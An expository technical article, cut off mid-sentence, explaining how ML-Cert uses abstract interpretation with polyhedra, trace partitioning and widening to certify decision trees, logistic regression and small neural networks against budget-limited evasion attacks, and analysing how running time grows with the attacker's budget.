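# Certifying decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks against evasion attacks with abstract interpretation: running time and the attacker's budget

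## Classifiers, attackers with a budget, and abstract interpretation

An evasion attack is a change to the input of a trained classifier, made at prediction time, that forces a wrong prediction. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. For example, suppose a credit company uses a classifier to decide who qualifies for a loan, and the classifier favours unmarried people. A married applicant who discovers or guesses this can lie about marital status and get a loan that they would otherwise have been refused. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) uses this example to motivate a method for proving decision trees safe. *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara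 and Lucchese, 2022) extends the method to logistic regression and neural networks.

The company could try a few lies and see whether any of them works. Many defences in machine learning rest on roughly this kind of evidence. NIST calls these defences empirical and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them. A proof would give a stronger guarantee. Some lies also take more effort than others (a false marital status takes one tick of a box, while a false income may require forged payslips), and an applicant has a limited budget for them. How long does it take to prove that no alteration within that budget works, and how does that time grow with the budget?

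### Three classifiers

An instance is one input to the classifier. It is a vector x = (x1, …, xd) of d numbers, called features, such as age or income. The classifiers here assign each instance a label, +1 or −1.

A decision tree is a nest of threshold tests. Each inner node compares one feature with a fixed number and sends the instance left if the feature is at most that number, right if it is larger. Each leaf carries a label, and the leaf that the instance reaches gives the prediction. Calzavara and colleagues work with a small tree over two features:

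- if x2 is above 10, the prediction is +1;
- otherwise the prediction is +1 if x1 is at most 5, and −1 if x1 is more than 5.

The instance (6, 8) gets the label −1 because x1 = 6 is greater than 5 and x2 = 8 is not greater than 10. If −1 is the correct label, the attacker wants +1 and can get it by lowering x1 to 5 or raising x2 above 10.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant k, and turns the sum into a probability. The probability of label +1 is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + k)), where w is the vector of weights and x is the vector of features. The model predicts +1 when this probability is at least one half, which happens exactly when w·x + k is zero or more. A proof about the prediction can therefore use only the sign of w·x + k, without the exponential. This matters because the tools described below handle linear expressions well but nonlinear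 ones badly.

The third classifier is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Neuron i in that layer computes max(0, wi·x + ki), where wi and ki are its own weights and constant. The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, adds a last constant, and predicts +1 if the total is zero or more. Each neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with an output linear in x. If we know which neurons are on, the total is linear in x and the network is as simple as logistic regression, but m neurons can have up to 2^m patterns of on and off.

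### Loss under attack

The usual measure of a classifier is its error rate L, the share of a test set that it labels wrongly. An attacker spoils this measure. Write A(x) for the set of all instances into which the attacker can turn x, with x itself among them, since the attacker may always do nothing. The loss under attack is the error rate after the attacker has replaced every test instance by the most harmful member of its set, while the true labels stay as they were:

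Lᴬ(h, D) = the maximum of L(h, D′) over all D′ in A(D)

Here h is the classifier, D is the test set, and A(D) is the collection of all test sets that the attacker could make from D. The attacker treats each instance separately, so the maximum can be found by checking, for each instance x, whether A(x) contains anything that h labels wrongly. The loss under attack is the share of instances for which it does.

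Checking every member of A(x) soon becomes infeasible. If the attacker can flip K binary features, each instance has 2^K variants, and Calzavara and colleagues conclude that building the full set is intractable. With K = 20, there are 1,048,576 variants of one instance and over a billion for a test set of a thousand. If features can take any real value, there is no finite list to check. A change can affect a decision tree's output only if it moves a feature across a threshold, so a finite set of representative attacks can cover all the others, though that set can still be very large.

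### Two kinds of budget

We have not yet said what A(x) contains. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training trees that resist evasion, gave an early full definition of the rule-based attacker. This attacker is a pair (R, K), where R is a set of rewriting rules and K is a budget. Each rule has four parts: a feature, an interval in which that feature must lie before the rule applies (the precondition), a range of amounts that the attacker may add to the feature, and a cost. The attacker may apply rules in any order and as often as the budget allows. Formally, x′ belongs to A(x) if a chain of instances leads from x to x′, where each step applies one rule whose precondition holds at that point and the costs add up to at most K.

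Calzavara and colleagues pair their small tree with an attacker who has a budget of 10 and two rules:

- r1 lowers x1 by up to 1, at a cost of 5, provided that x1 lies in [0, 10];
- r2 raises x2 by up to 1, at a cost of 4, provided that x2 lies in [5, 10].

This attacker succeeds against (6, 8). One use of r1 gives (5, 8), which the tree labels +1, and leaves half the budget. The attack set also contains (5.5, 8.5), which takes 9 units of the budget to reach, but the tree still labels it −1. Applying a rule uses the full amount of budget assigned to it, even for half a step.

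Whether (6, 8) is safe depends on the budget. With a budget of 4, the attacker can use r2 once but cannot use r1, so x2 reaches at most 9 and the instance is safe. At 5, the attack through x1 becomes possible. At 12, the attacker can also succeed by using r2 three times to raise x2 from 8 to 11. A larger budget also allows more combinations of rules. If we count only how often each rule is used, ignoring order and the size of each step, there are six combinations at a budget of 10 and sixteen at 20.

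Most work on evasion attacks assumes a simpler, distance-based attacker who may move an instance anywhere within a fixed distance ε. The distance is commonly L∞, which lets every feature shift by at most ε in either direction. The radius ε acts as the budget, but moving x1 by the full ε doesn't reduce how far x2 can move. A larger ε enlarges the attack set without adding any new sequence of steps to consider. In the example, an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can bring x1 no lower than 5.5 and x2 no higher than 8.5, so (6, 8) is safe, and it stays safe until ε reaches 1.

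Distances suit images, where a small shift in many pixels leaves a picture that looks the same to a person, but they fit loan forms poorly. As Calzavara and colleagues point out in *TREANT*, a realistic attacker may be able to push a feature in only one direction, may be unable to change some features, and may face categories instead of numbers. A distance of 0.3 between "married" and "unmarried" has no clear meaning. Rules can express all of these limits, and they can also imitate some distance-based attackers, such as one who may alter a fixed number of features at will. However, somebody has to write the rules and set their costs, and a proof of safety holds only against the attacker the rules describe.

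### Computing with descriptions of sets

Abstract interpretation is a general theory of approximating what programs do, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Engineers have used it for years to check aircraft software. Both a classifier and an attacker who picks rules until the budget runs out are programs, so a tool can analyse the two together.

Abstract interpretation runs a program once on a description of a set of values, instead of on one value at a time. The simplest description keeps only signs. A positive number plus a positive number is positive, but a positive plus a negative could be anything, so the result is "unknown". That result is correct but loses information. The kind of description used is called the abstract domain. In every domain, the description of a set must cover all members of the set, but it may also cover other values. This is called over-approximation,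 and each operation in the program needs an abstract version that meets the same requirement.

The interval domain keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable, but no relations between variables. The polyhedra domain keeps linear inequalities that may involve several variables, such as x2 − x1 ≤ 4. In *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, Miné (2017) compares the two by drawing the tightest box (for intervals) and the tightest polyhedron around the same set of points. The polyhedron includes fewer points from outside the set, but its algorithms are slower. In the lecture slides *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, Miné (2013) gives the complexity of intervals as linear and that of polyhedra as exponential.

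The example attacker shows how the extra computation improves precision. Starting from (6, 8) with a budget of 10, the attacker can use r1 twice, r2 twice, or each rule once. The tightest box around all reachable points is x1 in [4, 6] and x2 in [8, 10]. Its corner (4, 10) would cost 18, so the box includes attacks that are over budget. The tightest polyhedron is a triangle, with x1 ≤ 6, x2 ≥ 8 and x2 − x1 ≤ 4. It excludes that corner but still includes a few points that are over budget, such as (5.5, 9.5).

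A logistic regression that predicts +1 when x2 − x1 − 5 is zero or more labels (6, 8) as −1, because the expression equals −3. With the triangle, the expression can rise only to −1, so the instance is provably safe. With the box, it can reach +1 at the corner that exceeds the attacker's budget, so the proof fails. The box does not cause this problem for the small tree, because each test looks at a single feature. Every x2 in [8, 10] passes the test x2 ≤ 10, and the x1 range [4, 6] then includes values on both sides of the threshold at 5, so both labels are reachable and the analysis correctly reports a possible attack.

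An L∞ attacker is even easier to handle because the attack set is itself a box, which Intervals describe exactly. Any over-approximation arises later, when a classifier combines features.

### Branches and loops

After a program branches, the analysis normally merges the results into one description. Suppose a program sets i to 1 if j is positive and to −1 otherwise. The merged interval for i is [−1, 1], which contains 0, a value that i never takes. Trace partitioning keeps the two cases apart instead, but the analysis then has to track more descriptions.

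Loops are harder to analyze. Suppose a counter X starts at 0 and goes up by 1 as long as it is below 40. At the head of the loop, the interval for X is first [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and following it to the end would amount to running the program. Widening avoids this by replacing an upper bound that has grown between rounds with +∞, and a lower bound that has fallen with −∞. Here the interval becomes [0, +∞]. The test X < 40 reduces it to [0, 39] inside the loop, one more increment gives [1, 40], and nothing changes after that. Miné counts eight steps, and the count would be the same with 40 million in place of 40. But widening loses precision. On leaving the loop, the analysis has established only that X is at least 40, when it is exactly 40. A second, downward pass recovers the exact value in this program, but such a pass does not always help.

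Another of Miné's loops is closer to the attacker's situation. It increases two variables together, I from 1 and X from 0, and stops when I passes 1,000. The loop never tests X, so an analysis with intervals bounds I but finds no upper bound for X. With polyhedra, the analysis finds that I = X + 1 in every round, so the bound on I also bounds X.

An attacker's program has the same shape. Each round tests whether enough budget remains, but only the preconditions directly limit how far a feature has moved. If the analysis merges all rounds into one set of intervals, it loses the link between budget spent and distance moved. For the example attacker, the tightest possible intervals then let x1 fall to −1 and x2 rise to 11, where the preconditions stop them, for any budget that covers one use of each rule. Such an analysis is fast, and its running time hardly depends on the budget, because it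 doesn't track this link. Proving anything useful about a rule-based attacker requires a domain that can represent the link and a widening that preserves it.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares an instance safe when an attack exists. It is complete if it never reports a possible attack when none exists. Over-approximation makes a verifier sound but not complete. If the description of all attacked inputs leads only to the correct label, no attack can succeed and the instance is certified. If the description can also lead to the wrong label, an attack may exist, or the description may be too loose, as with the box and the logistic regression above. A safe instance reported as possibly open to attack is a false positive.

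Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A verifier must therefore give up full automation, generality or completeness. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness. A verifier that handles only one kind of classifier and one kind of attacker gives up generality, so it can be complete. Urban and Miné also caution that some tools are sound only for an idealised program that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds.

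If the analysis is sound, counting every test instance without a certificate as an error gives a certified loss that is at least the true loss under attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels 140 of 1,000 test instances with no attacker present, the attacker can flip 30 more, and the analysis adds 5 false positives. The error rate is 0.14, the loss under attack 0.17 and the certified loss 0.175. A lender could accept a gap of 0.005 between the last two. But an analysis that flagged all 1,000 instances without examining them would also be sound, and faster than any other, so a running time means little without the number of false positives.

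## How ML-Cert turns a model and an attacker into a certificate

Calzavara and colleagues built TreeCert for decision trees, then its successor, ML-Cert, which also handles logistic regression and neural networks. Both tools represent the attacker and the classifier as separate programs, feed the attacker's output into the classifier, and work out which labels the classifier can return.

### The attacker as a program

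The attacker program starts with an instance and a budget K, and then runs a loop. For the example attacker, with K = 10, each round draws a number from 1 to 3 at random:

- on 1, if x1 lies in [0, 10] and K is at least 5, the program adds a random amount between −1 and 0 to x1 and takes 5 off K;
- on 2, if x2 lies in [5, 10] and K is at least 4, it adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to x2 and takes 4 off K;
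- on 3, the loop ends.

This program draws at random instead of searching for a good attack. Every attack in A(x) is the outcome of some series of draws, so a statement that holds for all runs of the program holds for all attacks. The third option lets the attacker keep part of the budget and allows the program to stop. An attacker who has raised x2 twice has 2 units left, too few to apply either rule, so without that option the loop would never end.

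The method accepts any attacker that one can write as an ordinary program. For instance, Calzavara and colleagues encode the L∞ attacker by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each feature. One could also write an attacker for whom the second forged payslip costs less than the first. Rewriting rules cannot express this directly because their costs are fixed.

### The classifier as a program

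A decision tree becomes nested if-statements, one for each threshold test, with a return statement for each leaf. In the program, x1 is the value of a feature before the attack and x1′ is its value afterwards. The program for the example tree applies its two threshold tests to x2′ and x1′.

Logistic regression becomes a single test on the sign of w·x′ + k, which avoids computing the exponential. The program for a neural network adds one variable per hidden neuron, which holds the neuron's weighted sum and then its output after ReLU. A final test checks the sign of the network's total.

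Every step in these programs is a linear assignment or a linear test. Miné (2016), in *Abstract Interpretation III*, shows that polyhedra handle both exactly: a test adds one inequality, and an assignment rewrites the existing ones. So if ML-Cert reports a safe instance as possibly attackable, the model's arithmetic cannot be the cause.

### One analysis of the attacker for all instances

The obvious procedure is to take each test instance in turn and analyse the whole program, attacker and classifier together, from that starting point. But the attacker's loop is the same every time, and only the starting values differ. ML-Cert therefore divides the work between three modules:

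- ModelCoder, a Python script, reads the attacker's rules and the trained model and writes the two programs in Java.
- AttackerAnalyzer analyses the attacker's loop once, with the starting values of the features left open.
- ModelAnalyzer takes the result, fills in the values of each test instance, and analyses only the classifier.

With 2,000 test instances, the tool analyses the loop once instead of 2,000 times.

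This works only if the analysis of the loop relates the values before the attack to the values after it. Intervals cannot express such a relation, so if x1 can be any number, they can record only that x1′ might be any number too. Polyhedra can express it if the program keeps both values. Miné describes the general technique, which copies a procedure's inputs into separate variables and then infers inequalities that link the copies to the results. For a procedure that computes the largest of X, Y and 0, the analysis finds that the result is at least X, at least Y and at least 0. These inequalities hold for any input, so an analyser can reuse them wherever the program calls the procedure.

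ModelCoder accordingly gives each feature two variables, xi and xi′. It also adds a counter for each rule, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the attacker uses the rule. Let r1 and r2 now stand for these counters. If both features satisfy their preconditions, AttackerAnalyzer finds:

- x1 − r1 ≤ x1′ ≤ x1
- x2 ≤ x2′ ≤ x2 + r2
- r1 ≥ 0 and r2 ≥ 0
- 5·r1 + 4·r2 ≤ 10

The last line relates the budget spent to the distance moved, a relation that intervals do not capture. The module computes it with Polka, the Apron library's implementation of polyhedra.

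The analysis derives that inequality itself, and we can see how by following the two counters by hand, leaving the preconditions aside. At the start, (r1, r2) is (0, 0). After one round it may also be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the polyhedron covers the triangle between the three points. After two rounds the triangle has grown to r1 + r2 ≤ 2. No real attacker has the budget for a third use of any rule, but the triangle also contains fractional points such as (0, 1.5). That point uses 6 units of the budget and leaves 4, enough for one more use of the rule on x2, so the third round adds (0, 2.5). Including the other points reached this way gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2.5), which is exactly the set where 5·r1 + 4·r2 ≤ 10 and neither counter is negative. A fourth round adds nothing, so the analysis of the loop ends.

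### The instance (6, 8)

ModelAnalyzer sets x1 = 6 and x2 = 8. The inequalities then put x1′ between 6 − r1 and 6, and x2′ between 8 and 8 + r2.

The tree first tests whether x2′ is at most 10. Calzavara and colleagues reason that this always holds, because x2′ could exceed 10 only if r2 were greater than 2, which the budget does not allow. The tree then tests whether x1′ is at most 5. This test fails if the attacker does nothing, but it can hold once r1 reaches 1, which uses 5 of the budget and stays within it. Both the −1 and +1 leaves are therefore reachable, and since −1 is the correct label, the verdict is that the instance may be misclassified.

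The verdict is right here because (5, 8) is a real attack. ML-Cert reports only that a wrong label is reachable, without giving the attack, and its report would look the same for a false positive.

The same inequalities apply to any other classifier over these two features. In the logistic regression from earlier, the expression x2 − x1 − 5 starts at −3 for (6, 8), and the attacker can raise it by at most r1 + r2. The budget inequality limits that sum to 2.5, so the expression stays negative and the tool can certify the instance.

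### Merged paths and the instance (5, 11)

When the polyhedra domain merges two branches of a program, it takes their convex hull, the smallest polyhedron that contains both. It cannot keep the branches separate because polyhedra cannot encode disjunctions, as Jeannet and Miné (2009) point out in *Apron*. The hull may therefore contain many states that neither branch can reach. In an example from Miné, the hull of a line and a single point beside it is the whole strip between them.

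The analysis loses the preconditions in the attacker's loop in a very similar way. In runs that never use the rule on x1, x1′ equals x1, and x1 can be any number because the analysis runs before anyone has chosen an instance. In runs that use the rule once, x1 lies in [0, 10] and x1′ is up to 1 lower. The hull of the two cases allows x1′ to be as low as x1 − r1 for every x1, so the limit to [0, 10] no longer applies. The inequalities therefore allow the attacker to lower an x1 of 11, which the rule does not.

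Trace partitioning prevents this. A trace is one run of a program from start to finish. Mauborgne and Rival divide the set of all traces into groups and describe each group separately (*Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers*). They implemented the idea in Astrée, an analyser for programs of industrial size. They later proved, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, that every grouping their framework allows gives correct results. A poor choice of groups can therefore make the analysis slower or less precise, but it cannot make the analysis miss an attack.

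ML-Cert splits its groups at each line of the attacker program that changes a feature. The example attacker has two such lines, which gives four groups: the attacker can change neither feature, only x1, only x2, or both. The inequalities listed earlier belong to the group where both can change. In the group where only x1 can change, x2′ equals x2. Once ModelAnalyzer has filled in an instance, it discards the groups whose conditions the instance does not meet. For (6, 8), it discards three of the four.

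Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the benefit of trace partitioning with the instance (5, 11), which the tree correctly labels +1. The attacker cannot change x2 because 11 lies outside [5, 10]. With partitioning, the analysis has x2′ = 11, so the test x2′ ≤ 10 fails, the tree returns +1, and the instance is safe. They add that the proof requires partitioning, because without it the analysis has no record that the attacker could not change x2.

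The record would be missing, but their inequalities are enough without it. The rule on x2 can only raise that feature, so x2′ is at least 11 whatever the value of r2, and the tree returns +1. Even if x2′ could fall to 10, the tree would still return +1, because x1 starts at 5 and can only decrease.

We have to raise the budget to find an instance for which this tree needs partitioning. With a budget of 30 units, one such instance is (11, 4), whose correct label is −1. Both features lie outside their preconditions, so the attacker can change neither. Without partitioning, the inequalities still allow r1 = 6, which uses all 30 units and lowers x1′ to 5, where the tree returns +1. The analysis therefore reports a possible attack that does not exist. With partitioning, only the group in which neither feature can change remains, and the tool certifies the instance.

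An analysis that started afresh from (11, 4) would avoid this problem, because the precondition on x1 would fail in the first round. Partitioning therefore corrects a problem caused by analysing the attacker only once. TreeCert also analysed the attacker only once, but it did not use partitioning. In some of the experiments with ML-Cert, partitioning removed hundreds of false positives.

Within the group where both features can change, the analysis still merges runs that use the rules different numbers of times, so the polyhedron for (6, 8) includes the over-budget point (5.5, 9.5). A tree that returned +1 only when x1 was at most 5.5 and x2 was above 9.4 would therefore produce a false positive. Trace partitioning permits a separate group for each number of completed rounds, but the number of groups would then grow with the budget.

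Merging also loses precision inside neural networks, because each ReLU is a branch. Suppose two neurons receive the same input z, an attacker can move z anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The true difference is always zero. After the first neuron, the analysis merges "z is negative and the output is 0" with "z is positive and the output is z" into their hull, a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At z = 0, this triangle allows an output of up to 0.5. The second neuron outputs 0 when z is at most zero, so the analysis allows a first output of 0.5 and a second output of 0 at z = 0, which gives a difference of 0.5. If the network predicts +1 for differences of 0.25 or more, the analysis cannot rule out +1, although the network never predicts it.

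The triangle alone would have been harmless, since a linear expression has the same maximum over a set as over the set's hull. The error arose when the second neuron's test cut the triangle and kept a part that no real run reaches. The same thing happened when the loop cut its triangle to the points with 4 units of budget left and kept (0, 1.5). Logistic regression has only one test, at the very end, so its own program adds no false positives of this kind, whereas a network can add them at every neuron.

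### Widening and the budget inequality

AttackerAnalyzer finds the inequality 5·r1 + 4·r2 ≤ 10 only if its analysis of the loop converges without widening. Calzavara and colleagues explain that if the analysis has to widen, it drops the inequality to terminate.

The usual widening for polyhedra, as Miné defines it, compares the regions from two successive rounds. It keeps the inequalities of the older region that the newer one still satisfies, and it creates no new ones. If an analyser applied it to the example attacker after the second round, it would drop the older region's upper limit, r1 + r2 ≤ 1, because the newer region contains (2, 0). It would keep r1 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ 0 and the inequalities that tie x1′ to r1 and x2′ to r2, since those held in both rounds. The analysis would still have the distance moved per use of a rule, but no limit on the number of uses.

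The input (9, 7) has the correct label −1. To change the model's prediction, the attacker must either lower x1 by 4, which uses 20 units of budget, or raise x2 by more than 3, which uses 16. A budget of 10 is too small for either. With the budget inequality, the proof is easy because x1′ is at least 7 and x2′ is at most 9.5. Without the inequality, r1 can be 4, x1′ can reach 5, and the tool would report a possible attack.

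Analysers usually apply widening only if the loop has not settled after some number of rounds. For the example attacker, the loop needs three rounds and a fourth to confirm. Each round can raise the total number of uses by at most one, so with a budget of 60 and a rule that costs 5, the loop needs at least 12 rounds. A larger budget therefore means either more rounds or a greater chance that the analysis widens and loses the inequality, so this loop is one place where the budget can affect running time.

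Miné also describes a way round this problem, called widening with thresholds. The analyst supplies a list of inequalities, and widening keeps any that hold in both regions. For a rule-based attacker, the analyst can write the right inequality before the analysis begins, because it contains only the costs of the rules and the budget. If 5·r1 + 4·r2 ≤ 10 were on the list, widening would keep it, and the loop would settle in a few rounds at any budget. Calzavara and colleagues do not say that ML-Cert does this.

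### Counters that take fractional values

The claim in the published treatment of (6, 8) that x2′ cannot exceed 10 needs rechecking. The reason given was that r2 would have to be greater than 2, which would break the budget inequality. But r2 = 2.25 with r1 = 0 uses only 9 of the budget and would allow x2′ to reach 10.25. The largest r2 that the inequality permits is 2.5, which gives x2′ = 10.5.

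The step is valid if the counters are whole numbers, because the next whole number after 2 is 3, and three uses cost 12. Real attackers use each rule a whole number of times, but an analysis with fractional counters in effect lets them apply a quarter of a rule for a quarter of its cost.

Polyhedra are regions of real space, and Miné's course notes state that the domain abstracts integers as reals. Apron does let an analyser declare each variable as integer or real, and Jeannet and Miné mention that polyhedra may gain precision from "integer tightening" on the integer variables, but this tightening is optional. APRON's *NewPolka (‘pk.h’)*, the manual for the current version of Polka, describes a library that computes internally with exact fractions, and it lists the normalisation of integer constraints as an option of one function. Miné (2007), in *The Apron Library*, likewise presents tightening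 as an incomplete feature that the user has to activate.

Tightening would not fix the published step, because it works on one inequality at a time. In Miné's example, dividing 2X + 6Y ≥ 3 by 2 gives X + 3Y ≥ 1.5, and since X + 3Y must be a whole number, the right-hand side can be raised to 2. Tightening leaves 5·r1 + 4·r2 ≤ 10 unchanged, because 5 and 4 have no common factor to divide by and 10 is already a whole number.

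The integer hull, the smallest polyhedron that contains all the whole-number points of a region, would work. The combinations within the attacker's budget here are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and their hull is the triangle r1 + r2 ≤ 2. That gives r2 ≤ 2 and x2′ ≤ 10, as the published step requires. *Integer Polyhedra for Program Analysis* recommends tightening to the integer hull as a systematic way to strengthen an analysis whose variables are all integers. The attacker's features are real numbers, so ML-Cert would have to apply the hull to the counters alone, and computing the hull generally takes a lot of computation.

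Calzavara and colleagues do not say whether ML-Cert declares its counters as integers or turns on tightening. Their claim that x2′ cannot exceed 10 probably comes from their own whole-number reasoning, and Polka with its ordinary settings would probably treat the branch beyond 10 as reachable. This makes no difference for (6, 8), where a real attack through x1 exists. But (9, 8) is safe, because the attacker can lower x1 no further than 7 and raise x2 no higher than 10. With fractional counters, x2′ can reach 10.5, so the tool would report a possible attack on this instance.

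Their experiments reveal little about how often this happens. Every rule costs 2, 5 or 10 and every budget is a multiple of 10, so the budget always covers a whole number of uses of any one rule. Fractional counters therefore allow no larger change to any single feature than whole counters would, and a false positive like the one for (9, 8) cannot arise. Tests on several features at once can still produce errors like the one for (5.5, 9.5). An attacker with a budget of 10 and rules costing 4 and 5, as in the example, would be a harder case.

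### From verdicts to a bound on the loss

ML-Cert ends with one verdict per test instance, and Calzavara and colleagues combine the verdicts through an imaginary classifier, h#. Let Q#(x) be the set of labels that the analysis finds reachable from x, and let y be the correct label. Then:

h#(x) = y if Q#(x) = {y}, and h#(x) = −y otherwise

So h# errs on every instance without a certificate, and its ordinary error rate on the test set D is the certified loss described earlier:

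Lᴬ(h, D) ≤ L(h#, D)

To see why, take any instance x that counts towards the loss under attack. The classifier mislabels some member of A(x). The analysis covers every run of the attacker program, so that wrong label is in Q#(x), and h# errs on x too. The argument also covers instances that the classifier gets wrong without an attacker, since doing nothing is a permitted attack. It works for any loss that depends only on the number of wrong predictions, such as the error rate.

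Four of the instances used so far form a very small test set, and the classifier labels all of them correctly when there is no attack. The table gives the verdicts for a budget of 10, assuming that the analysis preserves the budget inequality.

| Instance | Correct label | Real attack exists | Verdict with whole-number counters | Verdict with fractional counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | −1 | yes | may be misclassified | may be misclassified |
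| (5, 11) | +1 | no | safe | safe |
| (9, 7) | −1 | no | safe | safe |
| (9, 8) | −1 | no | safe | may be misclassified |

The error rate is 0 and the loss under attack is 0.25. Whole-number counters give a bound of 0.25, which is exact, and fractional counters give 0.5, which is sound but looser. A small gap may not matter to a lender who wants only the total, but the result is less useful to a loan applicant whose case the tool has flagged, or to the clerk who has to decide it.

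### Extensions that ML-Cert leaves out

Calzavara and colleagues leave several extensions to future work and regard most of them as engineering. For regression, where the model predicts a number such as a salary, the analysis would return a description covering the predictions at all reachable leaves. If an attacker could reach leaves that predict 30,000 and 42,000, an interval analysis would return the range from 30,000 to 42,000. Problems with more than two classes need only a small change to h#, which would return any wrong label for an instance without a certificate.

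They also propose to handle tree ensembles by translating each tree and adding code that combines the votes. The translation is easy, but keeping the analysis precise may not be, and they say they want to study this. Suppose that one tree votes +1 when x1 is at most 5, a second votes +1 when x1 is above 5, and a third always votes −1. For any input, exactly one of the three votes is +1, so the majority is always −1. If the analysis merges the two outcomes of the first tree before it analyzes the second, it loses most of the link between their votes, just as it did with the two neurons, and a majority for +1 can appear possible. Keeping the outcomes separate avoids this, but the number of combinations can double with every tree of this size.

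Existing abstract domains mostly track linear inequalities, so they may describe smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, only loosely. Calzavara and colleagues expect that more complex networks and other activation functions will need new abstract domains. They would also like a tool that takes an error rate and finds the smallest budget with which an attacker can cause it.

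## What theory says about cost: enumeration and exact checks for each model

ML-Cert accepts some false positives to avoid listing attacks. An older method for decision trees lists them and produces no false positives. Calzavara and colleagues compare against this method in their experiments, and its running time is their main argument for abstract interpretation. How fast that running time must grow depends partly on what the method counts.

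### One attack per cell

A decision tree compares features only with fixed thresholds, so most changes to an instance don't change its path. Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019) built a training method on this fact in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. They divide the range of each feature at the values that occur in the training data, because the training algorithm places thresholds only there. A cell combines one interval from each feature. All instances in a cell take the same path through any tree trained on that data, so any single attack in a cell can represent the whole cell.

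For a finished tree, the thresholds that it contains are enough. In their work on TREANT, Calzavara and colleagues sketch a recursive algorithm for the rule-based attacker:

- find the rules whose preconditions the instance meets and whose cost the budget covers;
- for each such rule, take the range of values that the feature can reach in one use, and cut it at the tree's thresholds and at the ends of the preconditions for that feature;
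- create one new instance for each piece, moving the feature as far as the piece allows;
- repeat from each new instance with the budget that remains;
- return only the instances that have crossed a threshold.

They apply it to the instance (7, 9) and a tree that tests whether the second feature is at most 12. The only rule adds up to 3 to that feature, costs 1, and requires a value in [6, 10]. The budget is 2. The first use reaches [9, 12], which the algorithm cuts at 10, where the precondition ends, to get the new values 10 and 12. The rule can't be applied again from 12, which lies outside [6, 10]. From 10, the second use reaches [10, 13], which the algorithm cuts at the threshold of 12, and the upper piece gives 13. The algorithm returns (7, 13), the only representative that crosses the threshold. Cutting at thresholds alone would have produced only 12 on the first use and missed the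 attack.

Cells can far outnumber leaves. A tree with 256 leaves contains 255 tests. If these tests have different thresholds and are split evenly among four features that the attacker can change, they cut the space into about 17.6 million cells. The tree itself divides the space into only 256 regions, because it applies each threshold in one branch, while the grid extends every threshold across the whole space. An attacker with a small budget can reach only some of the cells, but enumeration still uses this finer grid.

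### Is the growth exponential?

Calzavara and colleagues say that the running time of enumeration follows an exponential trend in the budget. We can check this against the four rules they use for Census, a data set of demographic records. Each rule applies to a different feature, and their costs are 5, 5, 10 and 10. The table shows the number of ways to spend a budget on these rules, ignoring preconditions. We calculated these numbers from the costs, and they do not appear in the paper.

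| Budget | Combinations (how often the attacker uses each rule) | Sequences (the order counts too) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 30 | 69 |
| 30 | 80 | 517 |
| 40 | 175 | 3,861 |
| 50 | 336 | 28,821 |
| 60 | 588 | 215,125 |

The number of combinations is a polynomial in the budget, exactly (b + 1)²(b + 2)(b + 3)/6, where b is the budget divided by 10. In general, q rules with costs c1 to cq allow roughly K^q / (q! · c1 · … · cq) combinations when the budget K is large, so with four rules the count grows as the fourth power of the budget. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 multiplies the count by 3.75, while raising it from 50 to 60 multiplies it by only 1.75. The number of sequences, by contrast, grows exponentially, by a factor of about 7.5 for every 10 added to the budget.

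An enumerator doesn't need to follow every sequence. Each of these rules reads and changes only its own feature, so raising someone's age and then their working hours gives the same instance as doing it in the reverse order. A program that recognises instances it has already produced can merge the orderings. Calzavara and colleagues only sketch their algorithm and do not say whether it does this. On Census they measured growth by a factor of two to three for each step in the budget, much closer to the growth in combinations than in sequences.

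Neither count is the exact number of representative attacks. Cutting a range into pieces adds branches, but the number of cells limits the number of representatives. Once the attacker can reach every cell that the rules allow, a larger budget adds no new ones.

Growth from the number of features that the attacker can change is harder to avoid. If the budget covers one use of each of q rules, there are at least 2^q combinations, which is 16 for four rules and over a million for twenty. Calzavara and colleagues motivate their method with a similar figure of 2^K variants, where K is the number of binary features that the attacker can flip. Suppose an instance has 20 such features and each flip costs 1. A budget of 3 allows 1,351 variants, and a budget of 20 allows all 1,048,576, so a larger budget adds none.

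The running time is therefore exponential in the budget only if the algorithm treats different orderings as different attacks, or if the number of changeable features grows with the budget.

### An exact check for a single tree

For a single tree, we can avoid the cells altogether and work with the leaves. The tests on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, possibly an unbounded one. For each feature f, let cost(f) be the least that the attacker must spend on rules for f to bring it into the leaf's interval. This cost is zero if the feature is already there, and infinite if no series of rules can bring it there. The attacker can reach the leaf exactly when

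cost(1) + cost(2) + … + cost(d) ≤ K

This derivation uses only the definition of the rule-based attacker, not a published result. Suppose the sum is at most K. The attacker can then change the features one at a time, using the lowest-cost series of rules for each. A rule for one feature neither depends on nor changes any other feature, so earlier changes cannot block later ones, and the total cost stays within the budget. Conversely, suppose some attack within the budget reaches the leaf. Its steps for each feature form a valid series that costs at least cost(f), so the sum is at most the attack's total cost, which is at most K.

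An instance that the tree labels correctly is therefore safe exactly when this sum exceeds K for every leaf with the wrong label. The smallest sum over those leaves is the smallest budget with which an attack succeeds. For the example tree and its two rules, which lower x1 at a cost of 5 and raise x2 at a cost of 4, the check gives:

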